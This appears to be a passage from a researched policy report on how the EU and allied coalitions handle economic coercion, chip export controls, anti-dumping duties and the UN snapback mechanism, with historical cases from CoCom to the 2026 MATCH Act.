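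China did much the same in the dispute over electric cars. It opened investigations into European brandy, which comes mostly from France, and pork, of which Spain is a leading exporter. Spain had supported the EU's duties in an informal vote in July 2024. On a visit to China in September, its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, urged the EU to reconsider, and Spain abstained in the October vote. The pork investigation may not have been the only reason, because Spain also wanted Chinese investment in car and battery factories. The duties took effect anyway, under the reverse-majority rule.

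China can put pressure on member states by withholding investment as well as by imposing costs. At the Milan panel, the economist Carlo Altomonte pointed out that the Commission negotiates with Beijing over access to raw materials while national governments compete for Chinese investment. He suggested that the Commission review planned investments first and leave the final decision to the host country. This would let the Commission see when China was courting several members at once, but the host country could still accept the investment.

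The EU's dependence on both large powers adds to r. Italo Colantone wrote in IEP Bocconi's *Trade and Economic Coercion* (2026) that Europe relies on the United States for its security and on China for many critical inputs. In 2025, the United States did not have to threaten to withdraw troops for European governments to consider the risk, and no trade countermeasure could replace American support for Ukraine. Dependence on China is easier to measure. According to The News International's *EU plans tariffs and corporate aid to curb reliance on China* (2026), a Commission review of 835 products found more than 200 for which the EU gets most of its imports from a single foreign supplier, and in more than half of those cases the supplier is China. European manufacturers had already felt the effects of losing such a supplier in 2025 because of China's controls on rare earths.

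China has issued its warnings early. Bloomberg's *China Warns of Retaliation Ahead of EU Meeting on Trade Curbs* (2026) reported that on 29 May 2026, hours before the Commission met to discuss possible curbs on Chinese exports, a social-media account affiliated with Chinese state television wrote that Beijing could open investigations into discrimination and supply-chain security. The next day the commerce ministry promised to "resolutely take countermeasures" if the EU introduced new trade instruments, according to Bloomberg's *China Pledges to Retaliate If EU Imposes Trade Restrictions* (2026). The November warning against the emergency brake, which Euronews reported, came while the two sides were still negotiating over how to rebalance their trade. None of these warnings responded to an actual restriction. They reached governments while the Commission was still drafting its proposals,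 when a warning is easy to issue and may lead to a weaker text.

China also has much to lose from a trade war. It sells the EU over €1 billion a day more than it buys, so more Chinese than European exports would be at risk. ECFR's *Beijing hold’em* argues that Europe has considerable leverage in trade, technology and infrastructure but no strategy for how and when to use it, and recommends escalating in order to negotiate. *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance* (Wolf, 2026), a July study published by the German think tank cep, criticises the EU for still lacking clear guidelines for applying countermeasures. Its simulations indicate that countermeasures could deter China if they hit its economic weak points, and would work best in coordination with the EU's close trading partners.

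These arguments are about the EU as a whole. A simulation can show that 27 countries together would win a trade dispute, but a Spanish minister also has to consider retaliation against Spain's pork farmers. A target that understands the voting rules needs only enough ministers with similar worries to block a response.

### Letting the Commission make the finding

GTPO's main proposal is to move the finding of coercion from the Council to the Commission. Neither opening an examination nor making a finding imposes any cost on the foreign state, so in Schaupp's view governments do not need political control over these steps. They would keep control over countermeasures, which do impose significant costs. The Commission would also lose some discretion, because published indicators, such as a sudden fall in trade, would oblige it to open an examination, much as complaints and price data drive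 anti-dumping cases.

The law's history supports the objection that the obstacle is political. The Commission's original proposal would have let it make the finding of coercion itself, but the governments insisted on taking that power. The EU institutions then agreed a joint statement, reproduced in a Council of the EU document, that the arrangement set no precedent for other laws. Reversing the arrangement would require a qualified majority of the same governments to vote to give the power back. Even then, governments that feared retaliation could still oppose the countermeasures at the next vote.

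Part of the answer is that governments can vote on a reform when no member state is under attack, and that giving the Commission a general power is less provocative than accusing China or the United States in a particular case. The later vote would also be harder to avoid. Today a government can keep a case from becoming official by telling the Commission that the votes are missing. After a formal finding, it would have to refuse help to a country that the EU had already declared a victim.

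The reform would probably have made more difference for Lithuania than in 2025, when EU governments had already approved their countermeasures. The indicators are the less convincing part of the proposal. They can measure how much trade has fallen, but whether the law applies also depends on why the foreign state acted. A careful foreign government could also stay below the thresholds or apply pressure through private calls to companies.

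### Sharing the cost

In the invented example above, 27 units of damage would no longer stop the finding if all 27 governments shared the loss, because each would lose 1 and gain 2. GTPO wants this sharing of losses built into the procedure from the start, and cep's study also calls for compensation for the firms and member states that suffer most. The Commission's planned solidarity mechanism follows the same idea. In the Global Times article *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China*, Chen (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the mechanism would help companies find suppliers outside China and cushion the effects of retaliation. The article also said that the mechanism would need money just as member states were haggling over the EU's next long-term budget.

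That budget requires unanimous approval, so if the mechanism drew on it, a single government could hold up the payments meant to make a qualified majority easier to reach. A fund also cannot replace everything that a country targeted by the instrument can withhold. It can compensate a pork farmer for lost sales, but it cannot supply a factory that has run out of magnets or replace the American army for a country near Russia's border. Compensation would therefore help more against Chinese retaliation aimed at farm exports than against American pressure.

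Cost-sharing is still a political remedy in that money can change how governments vote, but a government needs to know when it votes that the payment will come. The failed loan to Ukraine showed how reluctant EU leaders are to promise each other open-ended support. A fund with a fixed size and fixed rules would be more believable than a promise of solidarity, although a country targeted by the EU could calculate how much damage would exhaust it.

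### A faster tool

In October, France and Germany proposed a rapid-response measure that the Atlantic Council describes as meant to strike back when other countries use trade as a weapon. At their summit on 15 and 16 October, EU leaders asked the Commission to use its existing trade instruments effectively and to add new ones urgently. But after the summit, Eyal (2026) wrote in *Why a ‘killer switch’ … may not be so straightforward* that there was still no consensus on what cutting off trade would mean in practice.

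Zurstrassen and Schaupp think that the EU already has the right instrument for responding to coercion, though it needs new ones for other purposes, such as reducing its dependence on a single supplier. If governments cannot agree to use the existing instrument, a faster one that depends on the same governments will not resolve their disagreement. According to Agence Europe's *Ahead of a policy debate on China*, the May 2026 letter in which five governments called for a more aggressive trade policy began with proposals that needed no new law, including more resources for the Commission's growing number of trade investigations.

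Speed would still have mattered over Greenland, when the first tariff was due 15 days after the threat. Under the existing law, the EU could in theory have adopted countermeasures in that time, to take effect if the tariffs did, but it would have had to complete an examination, a Council vote, talks with Washington and a committee vote. GTPO proposes shortening the procedure for urgent cases and believes that an adapted Anti-Coercion Instrument could do much of what France and Germany want.

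The News International's preview of the Commission's December package describes the emergency brake as a fast-track "kill switch" for imposing tariffs or restricting market access when a country threatens Europe's security of supply. The package would also bar high-risk suppliers from EU-funded clean energy projects and pay for stockpiles, joint purchasing and new sources of raw materials. The preview mentions no fund for states that suffer retaliation, but it may not cover every measure.

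As described, the switch responds to a danger to supplies, whereas the Anti-Coercion Instrument responds to an attempt to change a government's policy. In *Displacement Activity* (2026), the trade analyst Sam Lowe guessed in October that the package might include tariffs that apply automatically when one country's share of the EU market passes a set limit. Such a rule would reduce the finding to a calculation, so governments would not have to accuse anyone. But it would miss many cases of coercion. Neither China's customs block on Lithuania nor the American tariffs over Greenland had anything to do with the coercing country's share of a European market.

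The voting rule for the switch will probably matter more than its speed. If 15 governments have to vote for each use, China can keep looking for the few most afraid of losing its trade. If the Commission can act first and a qualified majority is needed to stop it, frightening four large states would no longer be enough to block action. But the governments first have to adopt the law containing this rule, and China's threats also target that vote.

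## Export-control coalitions and how suppliers are kept together

China can stop an EU countermeasure by intimidating enough governments before they vote. Export controls usually involve no joint vote, so the target can get around them if just one capable supplier keeps selling. That supplier has a good commercial reason to do so once its competitors have stopped.

### Why one seller can be enough

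Suppose a country buys 100 machines a year from three other countries, which sell it 50, 30 and 20. If one supplier stops selling, the other two can each raise their sales by half in the first year. After a few years, they can sell as many machines as the buyer wants.

| Who refuses to sell | Machines the target gets in the first year | Machines it gets a few years later |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 |
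| The largest supplier | 75 | 100 |
| The two largest suppliers | 30 | 100 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

If the largest supplier acts alone, it gives up 50 sales, deprives the target of 25 machines in the first year and has no effect after that. If the second supplier joins it, the smallest supplier's sales eventually rise from 20 to 100. An ordinary free rider only saves the cost of punishing, but a holdout from export controls also gains the sales its partners give up, and this gain grows as more partners join. The last supplier able to serve the target therefore has the largest c in the joining rule, though its p is 1 because the control fails without it.

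The success of an export-control coalition depends less on how many states join than on whether anyone outside it can make the goods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares chips with the goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear-related exports. Each of the group's dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. With so few suppliers, a coalition has fewer governments to persuade, which is one reason some proposals for an agreement on AI rely on chip export controls for enforcement.

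The table leaves out the target's own industry. A country that cannot buy machines has more reason to learn to build them, so even a coalition of every supplier may only delay it.

### CoCom and the veto on sales

Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union and its allies, and later from China. At the end its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It had no treaty and no penalties. The members agreed on lists of controlled goods by consensus, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country had to ask the others for an exception, which any one of them could refuse.

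A single member's veto can block sanctions in EU foreign policy, whereas in CoCom it blocked sales of listed items, so one strict member could keep a control in place for everyone. That member was usually the United States. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, it refused to approve exceptions for the Soviet Union until 1989.

The other CoCom members put up with the American veto partly because exceptions had been easy to get in calmer years. In the 1970s members sometimes asked for more than a thousand a year, many of them on behalf of American firms. Members could also drop a control they disliked. From 1952 CoCom restricted more goods for China than for the Soviet Union, and British exporters saw little point in the difference. In 1957 Britain announced that it would drop the extra restrictions. Most other members soon did the same, while the United States kept its own embargo.

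CoCom's hardest test began in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. CoCom rules forbade the sale, but the companies got the machines out by describing them to the licensing authorities as simpler models.

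CoCom learned of the Toshiba Machine deal in late 1985 from a former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in it. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial, and did little more until American officials pressed it with further evidence. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000, over a contract worth about $17 million. Two of its managers received suspended sentences.

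The United States Congress was much harsher. In 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 for a ban on imports from Toshiba. Toshiba and American companies that bought its components lobbied against the ban, and the 1988 law was milder. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and shut the parent company out of US government contracts, but left most of the parent's American business alone.

No CoCom member had approved the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale of milling machines to the Soviet Union, so the veto worked as designed. Detection and licensing failed, and CoCom could not punish anyone for that. Japan and Norway were worried about punishment from the United States, whose market both needed, and both tightened their export laws. The affair was probably less exceptional than Congress made it seem. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, and Norwegian police found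 that firms in other CoCom countries, including France, had sold the Soviet Union similar equipment earlier.

### Wassenaar and the missing veto

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 with Russia as a founding member. China has never joined. Wassenaar's members aim to prevent build-ups of arms and dual-use technology that could destabilise a region, but the arrangement has no declared target.

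Members still agree on the lists by consensus, but no member can veto another's sale. A government may approve essentially the same sale that another member refused within the previous three years. For certain sensitive goods, it only has to report the approval to the other members within 60 days.

The Wassenaar Arrangement updates its control lists by consensus, so any member can block the changes needed to keep up with technology. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has been a main target of other members' controls and has used its veto to hold up many updates. Other members have bypassed it by adding the same new items to their national lists. In 2024 several of them, including the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, adopted similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking tools. In 2025 the European Commission updated the EU's common list with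 items that Wassenaar had been unable to adopt.

Parallel national control lists prevent Russia from vetoing new controls, but they do not let governments veto each other's sales, as CoCom did. Each government can loosen its own list when it likes.

### Chip equipment, from 2022 to late 2026

The controls on chipmaking equipment began without any coalition. On 7 October 2022 the United States required licences for exporting tools to Chinese plants that made advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping those plants. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are leaders in several steps of chipmaking. But lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, come mainly from ASML in the Netherlands and from Nikon and Canon in Japan. Japan's Tokyo Electron could also have taken some of the orders that American firms had to refuse.

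In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment that they never published. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands followed with its own controls in September, though neither country's rules named China.

The Dutch controls came nearly eleven months after the American ones, and Chinese firms used the time to buy equipment. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, although part of the increase came from older orders that ASML could finally fill. Much of the equipment was for deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, a generation behind ASML's best machines. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made using DUV machines. ASML has never shipped its most advanced machines, which use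 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, to China. No other company makes EUV machines, so the Dutch government's refusal to allow their export was enough to keep China from buying them.

The partners then disagreed about older DUV machines and about servicing. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates, so a plant can keep running under a ban on new sales as long as suppliers keep servicing its machines. The United States had stopped its own companies from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese plants and wanted its partners to do the same. The Dutch government has restricted servicing less than the United States wants.

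When persuasion was slow, the United States used its own export law. That law covers a foreign-made product if it contains more than a set share of American parts, or if the maker used certain American technology to produce it. The seller must then get a US licence even if the product never enters the United States. In October 2023 the United States cut the permitted share of American parts to zero for some older ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese plants. In September 2024 the Dutch government took back the licensing decisions by putting those models under its own controls. That December the United States extended its rules to many more foreign-made tools, but exempted countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan.

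This arrangement gave both partners a reason to write their own controls, and Congress may now make it compulsory. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill would also cover more DUV machines than the Dutch rules do. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in ASML sales are at risk. ASML earned nearly a third of its 2025 revenue from China.

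Dutch ministers object mainly to the bill's reach. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", and the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December, and the EU's trade commissioner, Šefčovič, had voiced serious concerns a few days earlier. These last remarks come from *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese Communist Party outlet with an interest in showing the allies divided, but they match what the Dutch ministry told the news site Politico. A threat meant to make a member state adopt a particular export rule also comes close to the EU's definition of economic coercion. Washington could reply that the Dutch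 already share its security concern, at least partly.

The bill was still not law in early December 2026. Stanciuc writes that support for it in Washington has grown since reports linked Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China.

| Arrangement | What members decide together | If one member wants to sell what others restrict | Outside pressure on that member |
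|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Lists and exceptions | Any other member can refuse | US market access, in the Toshiba case |
| Wassenaar | Lists only | It can sell, and sometimes has to report it | None built in |
| US, Dutch and Japanese controls since 2023 | An unpublished understanding | It can sell unless US law covers the product | US rules on foreign products |
| MATCH Act, as proposed | Nothing | US controls apply after 150 days | The same rules, which the Commerce Department would have to use |

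### When the leader starts selling

While Congress debated binding the allies more tightly, the US government was loosening some of its own controls. In April 2025 it required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weakened AI chip designed for China to comply with earlier limits. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. The Chinese government then discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review H200 applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

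Later in 2026 policy moved the other way. On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced restrictions on Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Data centres now need a licence for the advanced chips they use to provide "significant" computing power to such companies, according to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. It exempts sales to many customers with an American parent company, as long as the seller reports them. It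 took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

In September 2025 the US bureau issued its "affiliates rule", which extended restrictions on listed foreign companies to any firm in which they held at least a 50 percent stake. Without the rule, a listed company can often buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In October China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each side suspended its measure for a year in exchange for the other doing the same.

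That year ran out in November 2026, and neither government brought its controls back. On 9 November China extended its pause by two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The same day, the US Bureau of Industry and Security postponed the American rule to the same date (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Two weeks later, China also extended its suspension of a near-ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, to 27 January (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two leaders were warm in public but still divided over AI chips and export controls. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit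 in Miami in December.

The affiliates rule would have returned automatically if the bureau had done nothing. That did not force a decision, because the bureau could extend the suspension on its own with a short notice, without a vote or public consultation. Meanwhile, the Dutch government has had to explain to ASML why it should refuse Chinese customers while Nvidia seeks their business.

### What persuades partners to follow

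Governments that join a leader's restrictions risk being left with the losses if the leader changes its mind. Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) built a theory of sanctions coalitions on this worry and tested it on 99 cases since 1945. Other states cooperated more when the leader had accepted high costs itself, because a government that has already hurt its own firms is less likely to be bluffing. They also cooperated more when an international organisation had called for the sanctions. Leaders could also win support by linking sanctions to other benefits. During the Falklands war of 1982, for example, Britain's partners in the European Community were bargaining with it over the Community budget while they decided whether to renew their sanctions on Argentina.

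One of Martin's cases closely resembles the present one. In 1981 and 1982 the Reagan administration pressed European governments to stop supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. But it had just lifted the American grain embargo on the Soviet Union to please farmers, so Europeans could see that Washington was protecting American exports. In June 1982 the administration extended US controls to European companies using American technology. Britain and France told their companies to carry out the contracts anyway, and Reagan withdrew the measure in November.

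The early history of the chip controls fits Martin's theory well. American equipment makers lost Chinese sales in October 2022, months before Washington's partners agreed to anything, and the Dutch and Japanese controls followed. By the same reasoning, the H200 sales and the suspension of the affiliates rule should have weakened the coalition, but the evidence for that is thinner. The Netherlands has kept its 2023 controls. Its ministers' complaints about the MATCH Act concern who makes the decision, and they might have objected to that even if the United States had sold China nothing. Allies may be responding more by refusing new controls than by removing existing ones, and the Dutch government's position on servicing is at least consistent with this.

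The leader can also fail to protect partners from retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took special powers over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. It mainly feared that the owner would move technology and production abroad, though the American affiliates rule would also have affected Nexperia. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of simple chips. The shortage eased largely because of the truce that the United States negotiated for its own reasons.

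### How coalitions fray

A leading state that wins partners may still be worse off than if it had acted alone. Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000) tried to explain why sanctions with more international cooperation had tended to succeed less often in the Hufbauer data. One possible reason was bargaining, since a coalition has to agree on its demands and a target can exploit disagreements among its members. Drezner found more support for an explanation based on enforcement, in which partners join under pressure but quietly let trade resume once attention has moved on, and a target that expects this holds out until they do. Cooperation did help when an international organisation backed the sanctions, because members found it harder to defect and the organisation could reassure each member that the others would comply.

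The chip-equipment coalition is what Drezner would call ad hoc. It has no secretariat, published text or complaints procedure. By his argument, the junior partners should backslide, but so far the United States has made the most visible retreat, and it did so on AI chips rather than the equipment that the three governments had agreed to restrict. The disputes over servicing look more like the bargaining problem, which he thought less important.

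His evidence also comes from sanctions meant to change a target's policy, whereas chip controls are mostly meant to deny China a capability. Such controls can slow China even if it doubts the coalition will last. However, a gap in the coalition does more harm to them than it would to sanctions of that kind, because a chipmaker can use a single shipment of machines for many years.

Washington has tried to give the wider group a more formal structure. In mid-November 2026 the United States and several partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes an effort by nine governments to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. InternetUA's *9 країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026),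 a Ukrainian account of the same report, lists the partners as Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. A Press Trust of India report in Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), counts ten signatories.

The signatories of the AI security declaration agreed to identify the infrastructure most exposed to Chinese interference and to coordinate its protection. They also promised to strengthen safeguards for technologies that could give another state a military or intelligence advantage if it obtained them illegally. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. A state could therefore sign the declaration and still sell China whatever its own law allows.

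The nine signatories also did not include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, or Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week. Of the nine, only the United States, Japan and South Korea are major suppliers of chips or the tools for making them. Qatar and the Emirates matter more as buyers and as hosts of large data centres.

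Pax Silica is an American initiative on AI supply chains. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, describes a reliable supply chain as indispensable to members' economic security. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan in the group. Bean reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but considers it the best-placed group of its kind. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (June 2026) names Singapore as a member. Five months later, Washington's remote-access rule listed Singapore among the places where buyers might pass chips on to China.

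None of this yet meets Drezner's standard for an institution that could stop a member from backsliding. Working groups could become one if members used them to compare licence decisions, as CoCom members did in Paris every week, but the reported terms do not require them to.

### Control of the hubs

Washington may not need willing partners if it controls something they cannot do without. Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) describes how trade, finance and data run through networks with a few very busy hubs. It argues that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and cut others off, provided the state also has agencies and laws able to use that authority. The paper's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company through which banks exchange payment messages. In 2018 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American pressure, although the EU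 opposed the American policy.

The chip industry fits this description only in part, because its hubs are in several countries. The United States has authority over the leading chip designers and the software they use. It also has leverage over ASML, whose light sources come from a subsidiary in San Diego. In 2020, when Washington cut Huawei off from foreign chips made with American technology, TSMC complied, although Huawei was one of its largest customers. But no American agency can order the Dutch government to stop ASML engineers from servicing a machine in Shanghai. Washington has to threaten ASML or persuade the Dutch government, and in 2023 and 2024 it used the threat mainly to get the Dutch to act under their own law.

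The MATCH Act would rely on the hub more openly. Because the Commerce Department would have to apply the controls, the president could find it harder to trade them away in talks with Beijing, which would partly answer the doubt Martin's theory raises about a leader. The Act would also remove much of the reason for allies to cooperate willingly. Farrell and Newman expect states pressured this way to try to build networks that avoid the hub. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, similarly said that limiting sales to China would push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. ASML has a commercial interest in this argument, but China's progress with older machines makes it hard to dismiss. ASML would also need years to replace an American light source, so its dependence on the United States will probably outlast this dispute.

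China has a chokepoint of its own. It mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), an unsigned blog post. In October 2025 Beijing announced controls that covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign products made with American technology. Within weeks Washington suspended its affiliates rule. A state that uses a chokepoint therefore has to consider which ones the target holds, and a partner that has none has to consider those held by both states.

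The truce protects the partners less than it protects the United States. China suspended only the October 2025 controls. Since April 2025 it has required licences for seven other rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Global Rift notes that this licensing never stopped. It also covers exports to Europe and Japan, so Dutch and Japanese manufacturers depend on Chinese licences for these metals while their governments decide what ASML and Tokyo Electron may sell to China.

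## Collective tools that do get used

Washington has to press its partners to maintain joint controls on chip equipment. Governments use some other collective tools more readily, sometimes against large states that threaten to retaliate. Vetoes, free riding and fear of retaliation hinder these tools too. They differ from the unused ones in who can start them, what happens if nobody acts, who bears the burden and how fast the process moves.

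### How an EU duty comes about

An anti-dumping or anti-subsidy case normally begins with a complaint from European producers. The complainants must account for at least a quarter of the EU's output of the goods, and the producers in favour must account for more output than those against. The Commission has 45 days to decide whether the evidence justifies an investigation, and it can also open one without a complaint. The firms that would gain from a duty gather the first evidence, and no minister has to accuse a foreign government.

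Commission investigators have to show that exporters dumped their goods or received subsidies, that this harmed European producers, and that a duty would not be against the EU's wider interest. They send questionnaires to companies and check the answers on site. An exporter that cooperates can get its own duty rate. If an exporter refuses, the Commission uses whatever information it has, which usually produces the highest rate. The accused firms therefore have a reason to help establish the facts, whereas a government accused of coercion does best to reveal nothing.

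The Commission can impose provisional duties before an investigation ends. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission originally had nine months to impose them in dumping cases, and a 2018 reform normally cut this to seven. Final duties must follow within 14 months of the opening, or 13 in a subsidy case, and normally last five years.

Under the reverse-majority rule, final duties proposed by the Commission take effect unless a qualified majority of governments objects. If more than half object but fall short of a qualified majority, the Commission has to consult them and go to an appeal committee, where the same threshold applies. Importers pay the duty at customs, so no government has to contribute money. The costs fall on European buyers, who pay more, and on any exporters the foreign government retaliates against.

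### Electric cars and solar panels

The European Commission opened its case on Chinese electric cars in October 2023 without waiting for a complaint. According to ABC News' *EU countries vote to impose duties on China EVs*, Chinese-built cars had risen from 3.9% of the EU's electric-car market in 2020 to 25% by September 2023. *Slamming the Brakes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a flurry of visits by Chinese officials to member states before the decision on duties, and China's investigations into European food and drink.

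The pressure probably moved some votes. In an informal vote in July 2024, 12 governments supported the duties and four opposed them. By the formal vote on 4 October, support had fallen to ten, and Germany had moved from abstaining to voting against. *EU approves steep tariffs on Chinese EVs, despite lack of majority* reports each government's position, which diplomats gave to Euronews.

| Position on the duties | Member states | Share of EU population |
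|---|---|---|
| For | 10 | 46% |
| Abstained | 12 | 31% |
| Against | 5 | 23% |

Torbidoni (2024) reported that there was no qualified majority for or against the duties, which left the decision to the Commission. The duties took effect at the end of October. They reached 35.3%, on top of the ordinary 10% tariff on cars, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Definitive Duties Adopted by the EU on Chinese Battery Electric Vehicles* (2024).

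With the same votes, a finding of coercion would have failed by five states and 19 percentage points of population. The opponents of the duties were much further from success. Even with all 12 abstaining governments, they would have had 17 states but only 54% of the population, so they would also have needed a large supporter such as Italy. Among the supporters, France, Italy, Poland and the Netherlands together had enough people to protect the duties.

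Szczudlik (2024), in *In Landmark Decision, EU to Impose Definitive Tariffs on Chinese EVs*, notes that abstentions in practice counted in favour of the duties. A government could therefore let the duties through without publicly offending Beijing. But not every abstention signalled support. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, suggested that the abstentions could be read as encouragement to keep negotiating with China.

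The reverse majority also makes it harder for a target to block action by threatening a few states. In the earlier invented example, each of 27 governments gained 2 from a finding, and a target with 27 units of retaliation could block it by threatening four large states. To stop a duty, the target has to get at least 15 states to vote no, since abstaining is not enough. Spread across 15 states, its 27 units come to 1.8 each, less than the 2 each would gain, so the threat fails.

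China retaliated anyway, with final duties on European brandy in July 2025 and on pork that December. The rule kept the threat of retaliation from stopping the vote, but it did not help the producers who bore the cost.

The EU had handled a similar dispute very differently in 2013. A group of manufacturers led by the German company SolarWorld had complained about Chinese solar panels and asked for duties on them. The EU had imported about €21 billion worth of Chinese panels and parts in 2011. The German government still opposed duties. China was a large market for other German industries, and European installers wanted cheap panels. Chancellor Angela Merkel called for a negotiated solution during a visit by the Chinese premier, Li Keqiang, in May 2013.

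In June the Commission imposed a provisional duty of 11.8%, due to rise to an average of 47.6% in August. The day after the announcement, China opened an investigation into European wine, which mattered most to France, a leading supporter of the duties. The two sides settled in late July. Most of the Chinese exporters agreed to a minimum price, reportedly 56 cents per watt, and a yearly limit on quantity. Those that refused paid the full duty.

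The EU's current anti-dumping law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/1036 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), allows the Commission to accept such undertakings instead of duties and to impose provisional duties if it suspects a breach. The threat of duties therefore remains after a settlement.

The voting rule had changed between the two cases. In 2013 the Council made the final decision, and a simple majority of governments could reject the duties. Most governments reportedly opposed them, so the Commission faced a real risk of defeat, and Beijing could see it. Early in 2014 the EU gave the final decision to the Commission and required a qualified majority, rather than a simple one, to block it.

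The new rule probably explains much of the difference, but the cases also differed in other ways. Panels are standardised and easy to price by the watt, whereas a minimum price for cars has to allow for different models and equipment. European governments were also warier of China by 2024. The earlier settlement did not save the industry, since SolarWorld filed for insolvency in 2017 and the EU ended the measures in September 2018.

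### Snapback: a veto turned around

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Western governments worried that Russia or China could veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal. According to Just Security, an online journal on law and security, this worry is the reason for the deal's snapback clause, which some proposals for an agreement on AI borrow.

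Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* contain the clause. Any state in the deal may notify the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance". Within 30 days the Council has to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions relief in place. If no member has submitted one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the resolution fails, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

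The Council therefore votes on whether to keep the relief, so Russia and China cannot use their vetoes to preserve it, and France, Britain or the United States can veto its continuation. The state that sends the notice judges the breach itself, so no separate finding is needed. That state can still halt the process by telling the Council that the parties have resolved the issue, which makes the 30 days a last round of bargaining.

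The clause also limits the damage to companies, because returning sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts they signed beforehand, provided the contracts complied with the deal. Without this protection, few companies would have risked doing business in Iran, and Iran would have gained little from sanctions relief.

In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, although it had left the nuclear deal two years before. It argued that the Security Council resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the 15 Council members objected, and when the United States declared the sanctions restored, almost no other government acted on the declaration. Even when a rule lets one state start the process, states still need to agree on which of them qualify.

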